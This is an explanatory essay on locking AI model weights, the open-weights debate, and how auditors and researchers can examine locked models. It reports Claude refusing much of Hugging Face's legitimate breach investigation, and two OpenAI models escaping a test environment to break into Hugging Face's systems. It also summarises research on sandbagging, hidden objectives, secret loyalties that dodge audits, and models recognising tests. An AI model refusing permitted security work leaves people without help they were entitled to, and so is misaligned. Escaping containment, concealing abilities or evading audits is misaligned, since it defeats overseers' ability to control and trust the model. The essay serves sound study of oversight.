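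Legally, the host still owes reports and payments, but in practice it has all four powers that come with an open download. Users keep the benefits of openness because OML 1.0 doesn't lock the weights, so it is poor evidence that they would keep most of those benefits under a lock. OML 1.0 might still persuade a developer whose only worry is payment to release weights it would otherwise withhold.

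### Is the model independent of its creator?

*OML* describes distributed models as "immutable artifacts independent of their creators", but this is in tension with its ideal version, which requires the owner's permission for every use. Cheng's slides define "monetizable" to mean that all use goes through the model's creator.

The two statements are compatible only if independence means that the owner can't change the model, because the owner can still make it useless by refusing to issue tokens. If the owner went bankrupt and nobody took over the key, a hospital's copy of the model would be unchanged but would give bad answers to everything.

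Cheng responds to part of this worry in the slides on *OML*. The owner could issue tokens through a smart contract, a blockchain program whose rules anyone can inspect. Outsiders could then see refusals and check whether the owner was following its own rules. But a customer who was refused unfairly still couldn't use the model.

Cheng also suggests that a smart contract, or a group of computers that share the work, could issue the tokens instead of the owner. If the contract gave a token to anyone who paid, the model could outlast its creator. The owner then couldn't refuse a dangerous request unless someone read the prompts and could overrule the contract. A single design can't make users fully independent of the owner and also give the owner full control over each use.

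Users can't stock up on tokens for offline work either, because they have to write each prompt before requesting its token. A ship's crew, for example, couldn't buy a month's supply before leaving port.

Cheng's slides mention another use for an OML model that avoids some of these problems. The owner runs a hosted service and also publishes the locked model. Customers who suspect the service has got worse can run the locked copy and compare the answers. This would discourage owners from secretly downgrading a model, but customers would still send most of their prompts to the owner's servers.

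A more promising approach is to give up per-use permission but keep the owner's other controls. The appendix to *OML* points out that a program in protected hardware can limit the number of queries by itself. An owner could deliver a locked model with an allowance of, say, ten million answers, with no further contact until the customer wanted more. The customer could work privately and offline, while the owner would still get paid and could ration answers. The hardware would have to keep the count after a restart. The owner would also have to rely on filters in the approved software to stop misuse, since it could no longer judge individual requests.

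### Permission by the period

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which works like a renewable lease, also doesn't require permission for each prompt. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the service that releases the key, both sign the policy that governs access. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation that the service encrypts the key so that only the program that supplied the evidence can open it. Someone who passed on evidence from another machine would get a key they couldn't read.

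Access ends when a renewal lapses. Pogorelec adds that it can end early if the agreed conditions change. Only approved software gets the key, so a customer who fixed a security hole in the software would need approval for the new version before it could load the model.

Siddique acknowledges the standard's limits. The software can record that it has wiped the key, but that record doesn't prove the key is gone from the machine's memory. The renewal system also needs a reliable clock, presumably because a customer could otherwise set the time back to extend the lease. The reference software passed all 91 of OPAQUE's tests, but Siddique calls this a self-test, not independent certification. The tests don't cover the cryptographic checks on graphics chips, which large models would need.

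Within weeks of the launch, on 14 October, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported that Anthropic would absorb OPAQUE's technology and teams. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, called the deal an acquisition. A Japanese report by 三村 (2026), *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, said Anthropic was taking in the team and OPAQUE was moving towards closing down, but that OPAQUE's open-source work would continue.

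Locked models can keep working after a company like OPAQUE closes, because under the standard the custodian runs the key service. If the builder controls the custodian, it can probably withdraw the model whenever it likes. An independent custodian could promise to keep renewing access as long as the customer pays and follows the policy, even if the builder changes its mind or goes out of business. The builder would have to accept that it couldn't withdraw the model for a reason the policy didn't mention, such as a dangerous ability discovered after signing.

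## The case that openness consists of the powers a lock removes

Even with an independent custodian, a customer's model would run only while someone else allowed it. Many advocates of open weights object to that dependence, however fair the terms. They consider a model open because of what people can do with it without asking permission, so they see a locked model as a closed model that runs on the customer's computer.

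The most widely supported recent statement of the case for open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that Dario Amodei answered the same month. It defines open-weight models as ones "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". A locked model doesn't meet this definition because its users can't inspect the weights and can modify them only with tools the owner offers.

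### What the signatories want from openness

The signatories argue that open weights create competition among AI developers and among the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and applications. If ten hosting companies can run the same open model, a customer who dislikes one company's prices can move to another. The owner of a locked model could prevent this competition by approving only one host or one make of chip.

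Advocates of open models value competition partly because AI is already concentrated. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, a startup that develops open models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who has no such product to sell, also considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

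The letter's next argument is about dependence on a supplier. Organisations want to keep the knowledge and abilities they build up with AI, and the signatories say open weights let them "own that value". Suppose an insurer spends two years fine-tuning a model on its own claims. It can keep the result if it started from an open model. With a leased model, its changes are useless without the original weights, so the insurer loses its own work if the owner refuses to renew the lease.

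The signatories also expect openness to make AI safer. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

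Twenty-five companies signed at first, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google joined within days, after coverage had focused on their absence, according to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Anthropic did not join. Microsoft later counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories.

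Signing the letter did not commit a company to releasing anything. The signatories asked the government not to restrict open models, which a company can support while selling locked ones. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that how a company makes money helps predict its position. NVIDIA, for example, benefits from any model that creates demand for its chips. It also supplies hardware for locking weights, and two of the companies it names as users of that hardware, Dell and SpaceX, signed the letter too.

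### Permission and the definition of open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test than the letter. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to:

- use the system for any purpose, without having to ask for permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
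- share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

Users must also have the system in the form a developer would choose to modify it. For AI, this means the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply when a developer releases only the weights and calls them open source.

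None of the three locked designs counts as open by this standard. Per-query authorisation and renewable leases both depend on continuing permission, and even the buyer of a sealed offline copy can't study the weights, change them freely or give the model to anyone else.

Most popular open-weight models also fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that Pythia and OLMo passed when volunteers tried out the definition, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. But people who download Mixtral can run, alter and copy its weights even though they don't know exactly how its developer trained it. The definition shows that a locked model isn't open source, but advocates need a further argument to show that a locked model is worse than Mixtral.

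The Open Source Initiative derived its four freedoms from the Free Software Foundation's older definition of free software, which explicitly covers revocation. In *What is Free Software?*, the foundation states that users' freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". Under this definition, a program isn't free if its developer can revoke the licence of a blameless user or add restrictions later. Users must also be able to run the program without communicating with the developer.

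The foundation also objects to devices that run the manufacturer's modified versions of a program but block the user's. It calls this "tivoization" and restricted it in version 3 of its General Public License. It says the practice makes the freedom to change a program "an empty pretense", even if the source code is public. A locked model works in much the same way if a machine can get the decryption key only while running software the model's owner has approved.

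The foundation, however, still counts a program as free software if it arbitrarily rejects some inputs, because users can remove the code that does this. By this standard, the simplest design in the OML proposal might be acceptable, since anyone could delete its permission check, but the preferred design would not be, since removing the check ruins the model. Better engineering can't settle this disagreement, because the foundation objects to the feature that makes the lock secure.

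### Why advocates want weights nobody can withdraw

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats irrevocability as a danger, as Amodei does. Many advocates of open release regard it as a benefit, because an owner who can revoke a criminal's access to a model can also revoke anyone else's.

Users of open models want protection from the model's owner, who might raise the price or retire the model, and from the owner's government. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for all customers to comply with an American export-control order. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026) describes companies turning to models they could run themselves. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, presented its new release as a response to Washington and argued that nobody should be able to withdraw advanced AI at will.

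Customers could also lose a locked model if its owner went bankrupt, even if nobody wanted to cut them off. Readable weights protect users in all of these cases because users can run them without anyone's cooperation. An owner's promise never to revoke access gives them weaker protection, since a government could order the owner to break it and an insolvent company might be unable to keep it.

Alex Gladstein applies this argument to political activists in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026). He works for the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. He imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, a government can ask the company for information about her, and a spy or rogue employee can steal her data. She may not be able to open an account at all,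 because hosted services generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank. She can avoid these problems by running an open model on her own laptop.

Gladstein reports that activists have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. He admits that models small enough to run on a phone are still too weak for the assistants activists need, so for now his argument applies mainly to people with better computers.

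A sealed offline copy could keep the dissident's plan as secret as open weights would, but she would have to get it from the model's owner, who would know that her machine had one. A list of customers could endanger her even if nobody could read her prompts. She would also need approved hardware, and she couldn't pass the model on to other activists. With open weights, she could get the file from a friend, even if her government had blocked the website that distributes it.

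The police can use the same file. Gladstein accepts that authoritarian states use AI for surveillance and censorship, but argues that activists need AI to fight them. Withdrawing a model would hurt such a state only if the state depended on it. In his reply to the letter, Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its own army and security ministry. A developer's power to revoke access wouldn't affect that model, though it might restrain a smaller dictatorship that buys its AI abroad.

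### Amodei's reply

Writing for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". But he doesn't believe that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

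His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Building a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds a similar imbalance in computer security, where attackers need only one weakness and defenders have to cover everything.

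The signatories wrote only that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety, which is compatible with Amodei's doubts. Both sides could be right if open models help defenders in computer security, where a fix can spread in hours, and help attackers in biology, where a vaccine takes much longer.

An incident in July 2026 supports the letter's point about computer security. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help investigate. Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company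 Z.ai, which helped it work out what had happened.

A locked copy of Claude with the same safeguards would have refused too, even on Hugging Face's own servers. The investigators needed a model whose developer hadn't decided in advance which security work was acceptable. But we can't conclude from one case that open models help defenders on balance. *Media Monitor* reports that by late September Anthropic was arguing that the next version, GLM-5.3, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

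Amodei's doubts about safeguards are well founded. Outsiders who examine an open model can publish a fix for a flaw, as they do with open-source software. People usually install software fixes because the flaws put them at risk, but a fix that stops a model from helping to make a bioweapon protects other people, and someone who wants the weapon can keep the old version. Researchers may therefore learn a great deal about a model when many people examine it, without the most dangerous copies becoming safer.

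None of this weakens the argument about control, which Amodei accepts. He and the signatories disagree about how often the danger outweighs the benefits of control, and he wants that settled by testing models before release.

### Openness as a principle and as a means

Some advocates value openness in itself. The Free Software Foundation calls free software "a matter of liberty, not price", and considers a program that its users don't control an instrument of unjust power. It recognises that some nonfree licences restrict users more than others, but considers all nonfree distribution equally unethical. It would therefore object to a ten-year lease on model weights as much as to a lock that required permission for every query.

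OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open technology, also says in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that open source "is not a gradient, it is a binary". The Open Source Initiative is more flexible and has worked with the G7 governments on a shared vocabulary for degrees of openness.

Other advocates want what open models currently provide, such as low cost, privacy and the ability to adapt a model. Brookings gives the example of a rescue drone, which can't wait for an answer from a distant server. A locked model on the drone would answer as fast as an open one, but it would probably cost more, because charging for use is a common reason for locking a model.

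The Open Source Initiative itself often makes the practical case. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, it tells businesses that an open model lets them keep using the same version, inspect its behaviour, fine-tune it and run it offline. A sealed offline copy supplied with good fine-tuning tools could offer all of these, although it would not meet the organisation's definition of open source.

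If a lock's owner never refused anyone, a business that wanted a private, adaptable model at a reasonable price would have little to complain about, but the Free Software Foundation would still object that the owner could refuse. Gladstein's activists have practical aims, but they would have reason to side with the foundation. A hostile government could pressure the owner to revoke access at any time, so the activists couldn't safely assume that the owner would never do it.

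## Auditing a model whose weights cannot be read

The companies behind July's letter on open weights expect openness to make AI safer, partly because many researchers can examine an open model and report its weaknesses. A lock threatens this benefit because an auditor who can't read the weights has fewer ways to test the model.

An audit here is a structured test of a model, usually by someone outside the company that made it. Open weights help auditors in three ways. Auditors can study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. They know exactly which file they tested, so anyone with the same file knows that the findings apply to it. And they don't need permission to run a test or publish the result. A locked model might offer the first two benefits but still require auditors to get permission.

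### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more than a model's answers. At the time, outside auditors of leading models generally had only black-box access, so they could send queries and read the outputs. The paper compares this with four other kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
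|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Standard tests and searches for harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model without copying the weights | Use of gradients and activations, and fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, plus copying |
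| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results | Better-chosen tests, and tracing faults to their causes |

Activations are the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. Gradients measure how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. An auditor looking for a prompt that defeats the safeguards can use gradients to choose which changes to try instead of guessing.

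An auditor who can only query a model may find faults but can't rule them out, however many queries they run. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With queries alone, they can only collect answers and look for a pattern. With access to the model's activations, they can also check whether anything inside it distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing seems to, that is much stronger evidence that the model treats them alike than finding no pattern in its answers.

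Fine-tuning can uncover dangerous abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. These abilities matter less in a locked model than in an open one, because users can't restore them as long as the lock holds.

Auditors could still examine a locked model in depth if they had de facto white-box access, which permits every technique in Casper and colleagues' comparison that full white-box access does, except copying the weights. But some analyses could leak the weights. For example, an auditor who received certain combinations of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the model. The owner would therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about them.

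Auditors' access to documents doesn't depend on the lock. The owner of a locked model could share its training data with them, which most developers of open-weight models don't do, without exposing the weights.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend a more modest standard, with black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. They point out that the results of black-box audits faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. They leave open when auditors need more access.

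A locked local copy is better than a hosted model for black-box audits. The owner of a hosted model can normally see auditors' questions and might train the next version on them, deliberately or by accident. Auditors who run a locked copy offline can ask as many questions as their hardware can handle without revealing any to the owner.

### What deeper access finds

Researchers have tested the value of deeper access by training models to misbehave in secret and challenging auditors to find out how. In a 2025 test by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries failed. The comparison doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the successful team also had the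 training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities during a test. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditing team spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and activations, and judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly, still worse than chance.

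Probes, small programs trained to detect deception from a model's activations, did better than black-box methods in this game. But the opposing team had given some honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off false alarms.

Fine-tuning was the most useful technique. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could become may not need that proof. A lock that let auditors do small amounts of fine-tuning would preserve this method. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag without being trained to may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

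Other evidence is less favourable to white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. They gave an AI agent different tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour. With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% and needed only black-box access. It used a second AI model to write varied openings for the target model to continue.

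White-box tools helped with some models and made the agent worse at auditing others. In one case, the agent had detected a model's hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that translates activations into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. The agent often had useful evidence from inside the model but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

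The best black-box tools required more than a chat window. They had to feed the model raw text, make it write the user's side of a conversation, or choose the first words of its reply. The owner of a locked model controls the software that handles every prompt and could block all three. An owner who wanted credible audits could allow them while revealing little about the weights.

Goyal and colleagues asked how far auditors could make up for shallow access with more data and computing power. To measure whether a model treats two groups differently on average, auditors mainly needed more queries. Seeing inside the model rarely helped, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

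To detect lies, the team trained probes on four open-weight language models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes without internal access averaged 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. Probes that also used one internal layer averaged 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Using more layers added little, so an owner who exposed a single layer would give auditors most of the benefit of full access, at least for this task. But on kinds of lie the probes hadn't been trained on, even those with full access averaged only 0.67.

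Goyal and colleagues also studied a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different one. In tests on small classifiers, auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, and access to internal layers helped. Locked local models offer another defence because the auditor can run them without going through the owner. If attestation shows that the machine is running honest software, the owner cannot substitute an answer.

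That defence doesn't work if the model itself behaves differently during a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that good behaviour under questioning is no longer strong evidence of safety, because capable models can recognise tests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models whose secret loyalties black-box audits missed unless the auditors knew whom the models served. Deeper access is therefore most valuable when a model may be concealing something, although current white-box methods often miss concealed behaviour too.

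### Running an audit inside protected hardware

An auditor can use a model's weights without seeing them if both sides send their secrets to protected hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that also keeps the auditor's questions from the owner. Suppose a government institute has a secret set of questions about biological weapons and wants to try them on a company's model. The audit would run roughly as follows:

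1. One side starts a machine with protected hardware. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special powers over it.
2. Each side asks the hardware for a signed measurement of its software and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The company can supply a mock model so that the institute can write and debug its test program.
4. The company uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The institute uploads its encrypted questions and its test program.
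5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages, if the hardware confirms that the hidden code uses only approved functions that can't send data out.
6. When both sides approve, the machine runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

The institute learns how the model performed but doesn't get the weights, and the company doesn't see the questions. Trask and colleagues say this arrangement would normally fail only if the machine's operator colluded with the maker of its chips, or if the software had a flaw.

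A customer with a locked model already has most of the equipment needed for an audit, so an auditor could run a test on the customer's copy. But in a design like NVIDIA's, the machine wouldn't get the decryption key until the model's owner had approved the auditor's program.

### How far the trials have got

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined ran an early trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the test took under two hours once the model and data were in place. It used GPT-2, a small model whose weights were already public, and five entries from a public set of biology questions. The trial showed that a company and a government could share control of a test, but neither risked exposing confidential material.

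In 2026 Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Auditors from AVERI, a nonprofit institute, brought prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test for harmful content specific to Singapore. The team puts the extra computing at under 5%, and says legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

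This trial still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of the code was too difficult to rewrite using open components, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. A Google service also signed and checked the attestation. The largest models would need many chips working together, which the team has not yet tried. The auditors judged the model by its outputs, so the trial demonstrated only a private black-box audit.

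Costs depend heavily on the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on protected ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an unprotected graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed copy. Most of the difference came from not using a graphics chip, since the protection only about doubled the cost.

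Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need to trust the hardware. They let an owner prove mathematically that a particular model produced a result, without revealing the model. But Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect both proofs and protected hardware will have to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them at scale. For now, protected hardware is much closer to practical use.

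### Checking that people use the audited model

An audit is of little use to a hospital if the owner tested one model and delivered another. With open weights, the hospital can calculate the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one in the audit report.

Schnabl and colleagues' system does the same for weights that the hospital can't read. After an audit, the protected hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. When someone uses the model, the hardware checks that the loaded weights have the same hash and stops if they don't. It can also sign each answer, so that a patient harmed by bad advice could show which model gave it and what score that model had received.

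Attestation sometimes provides a better check than open weights do. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model can check the file against a hash, but someone who uses the model on a stranger's server can't tell which file the server has loaded. Attestation could show them, but they would have to trust the chip maker, which the hospital doesn't have to do.

Matching weights also don't guarantee matching behaviour. The owner might change the hidden instructions that precede every prompt, or the filter on the answers, so the signed statement has to cover the surrounding software. Compression can change a model's behaviour too. Schnabl and colleagues' system lets an owner audit a compressed model as an approximation of the full one, but in their experiment the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

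If the owner of a leased model makes customers accept a new version, the old audit won't apply to it, but customers will see that the hash has changed. So a well-designed lock can largely preserve the benefit of knowing which model the auditor tested.

### An auditor the owner dislikes

The freedom to test a model without its owner's permission is much harder to preserve. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, nothing runs until both sides approve, so the owner can veto any test. Beers and Toner say that in OpenMined's projects up to 2025, owners could approve or deny every research question. According to Casper and colleagues, owners might refuse even if their secrets were safe, because a thorough audit can reveal poor performance or careless management, which could damage the company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits.

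Developers that welcome audits may still try to control them. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for evaluators working inside the two companies. But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies' worry about trade secrets may be sincere, but information a company considers secret can also be evidence of how risky its model is.

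The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how narrowly a developer can limit an outside audit. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Readers have to rely on the investigators' word for this, since nobody else can repeat the investigation.

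Suppose an auditor finds that a locked medical model gives worse advice to patients who write in poor English, and she angers the owner by publishing the result. Whether she can continue testing the model depends on the lock. Under per-query authorisation, the owner can stop her the same day. With a lease, she can continue until it ends. With a sealed offline copy, she can keep querying the model for as long as the hardware works, although the licence might forbid this and the owner might refuse to sell her the next version.

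Under any lock, an auditor could investigate the cause of a behavior inside the model only with tools the owner had approved. Other auditors checking her findings, and experts disputing them, would face the same restriction. With an open model, they could all download the weights.

A legal right of access would help an auditor. Beers and Toner propose laws that protect auditors from retaliation and require owners to cooperate with important research that they would rather refuse. They cite a proposed American law that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A similar law for locked models could require owners to approve a vetted auditor's program.

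Such a law would have to be specific, because an owner could obey a vague one by offering shallow access for a few days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, from black-box queries with minimal information to full white-box access with comprehensive information, and would reserve the deepest for cases such as a large jump in a model's abilities. Evaluators also need enough time. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, before its release.

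The owner might also be in another country, or delay for months while lawyers argued. An independent key holder could deal with this by approving the test directly. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes a model in protected hardware that runs only when two of three parties agree: the company, a national regulator and an ethics committee. The regulator and the committee could approve the auditor's program over the company's objection. If the hardware sent the results straight to the auditor, the company couldn't suppress them either, unless she had signed an agreement allowing it to.

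OpenMined accepts that a model remains closed if one company keeps most of the control. At the other extreme, it imagines a system in which any two of millions of citizens could approve a use, so almost nobody would be refused. This seems reckless for ordinary use, because two criminals could approve each other's requests. It is more reasonable for audits, where the hardware releases only a limited set of results and a mistaken approval would do less harm.

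A legal right and an independent key holder would therefore together protect the auditor in this example reasonably well, if somebody had accredited her. They would do less for a student with an odd hunch or a critic whom the regulator also disliked. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between giving a few evaluators deep access and giving many independent ones shallow access, and locking the weights makes that choice hard to avoid.

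Auditors also need open models to develop their methods. Taylor, Sheshadri, Goyal and their colleagues all ran their language-model experiments on open-weight models such as Llama, which they could retrain to deceive without asking Meta to approve each experiment. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones. An approved auditor can run a proven test on a locked model, but inventing the test often takes many failed attempts, which owners would have little reason to approve.

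## Research and adaptation without free use of the weights

Most academic groups can't train a large model themselves. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that academic laboratories built about 65% of the largest models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Academics increasingly study models that companies have published. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. By 2021, about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, studied BERT models or ran experiments on them, and the 65 teams behind those papers didn't need Google's approval for their experiments.

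Researchers could do much of the same work on a locked model if the owner supplied the tools each experiment required.

### What each kind of research requires

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied what outside researchers need from hosted models, and most of their findings apply to locked ones. They analysed 66 papers on AI safety, interviewed 12 researchers and sorted access into five categories:

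- Sampling means sending prompts and collecting answers, sometimes with the probability of each possible next word.
- Fine-tuning may include using a training method the researcher designed.
- Inspecting means looking at weights, activations or gradients.
- Modifying means changing values inside the model while it runs. In an ablation, for example, a researcher sets one part to zero to find out what the model can no longer do.
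- "Meta" access covers training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and facts about how the developer built them.

Only 6 of the 66 papers relied entirely on a hosted API. None of the six was among the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as intended) or interpretability (explaining how they work inside). Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on, and one described dropping "entire projects" because they lacked access.

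These figures show what access researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Bucknall and Trager point out that someone can ablate part of a model without knowing its original values, or train a probe on activations without seeing the exact numbers. Their interviewees disagreed about how much research could be done this way. One said interpretability research currently needed "everything". Another thought researchers could map what happens where in a model without seeing its numbers, and a third warned that even this would reveal a lot about the model's design. A year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question what research is possible with access between black-box and white-box.

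Most common uses of open weights don't strictly require the user to read them:

| Activity | What it requires | Possible on a locked model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing internal activity | Activations and gradients | Yes, with approved tools |
| Editing or ablating parts | Changing values during a run | Yes, with approved tools |
| Fine-tuning | Training where the weights are decrypted | Yes, if the owner allows it |
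| Compressing | A program that processes all the weights | Yes, but the smaller model needs a lock too |
| Merging two models | Both sets of weights on one machine | Only if both owners agree |
| Comparing checkpoints | Snapshots from different stages of training | Only if the owner supplies them |
| Rerunning old experiments | The same model, still working | Only while access lasts |

Protected hardware can run any of these calculations and release only the result. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model's largest weights cluster in certain layers can use a program that counts them in each layer, without seeing the weights herself. But the approved tools have to be flexible enough that researchers don't need a new approval for each new idea.

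Merging usually means averaging the weights of two models that started from the same base. This is easy with open models but awkward with locked models from rival companies, because each company would have to trust software that handled both models. Researchers often can't get checkpoints from earlier in training for open models either, because many developers publish only the finished version.

### Experiments on a model held elsewhere

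The best existing substitute for holding a model's weights is a remote white-box service. The main example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free software library. As Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain, an experiment runs as follows:

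1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names the points in the model where she wants to read or change something.
2. NNsight records these steps as an "intervention graph" instead of running them immediately. The graph specifies which of the model's values go into the experiment and which results go back into the model.
3. Her computer sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded.
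4. The server runs the model with her steps inserted between the model's own. A very large model is spread over many chips, each of which receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the weights.
5. The server returns the values she marked for saving, and nothing else.

In one demonstration, the team gave a Llama model the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a high value. The model then produced "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention took three lines of code.

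NNsight can also collect gradients, change weights and run training loops. Researchers work on a copy of the parameters, so one person's ablation doesn't damage the model for everyone else. The one logical limit is that an experiment can't use a value to change an earlier step that the value depends on.

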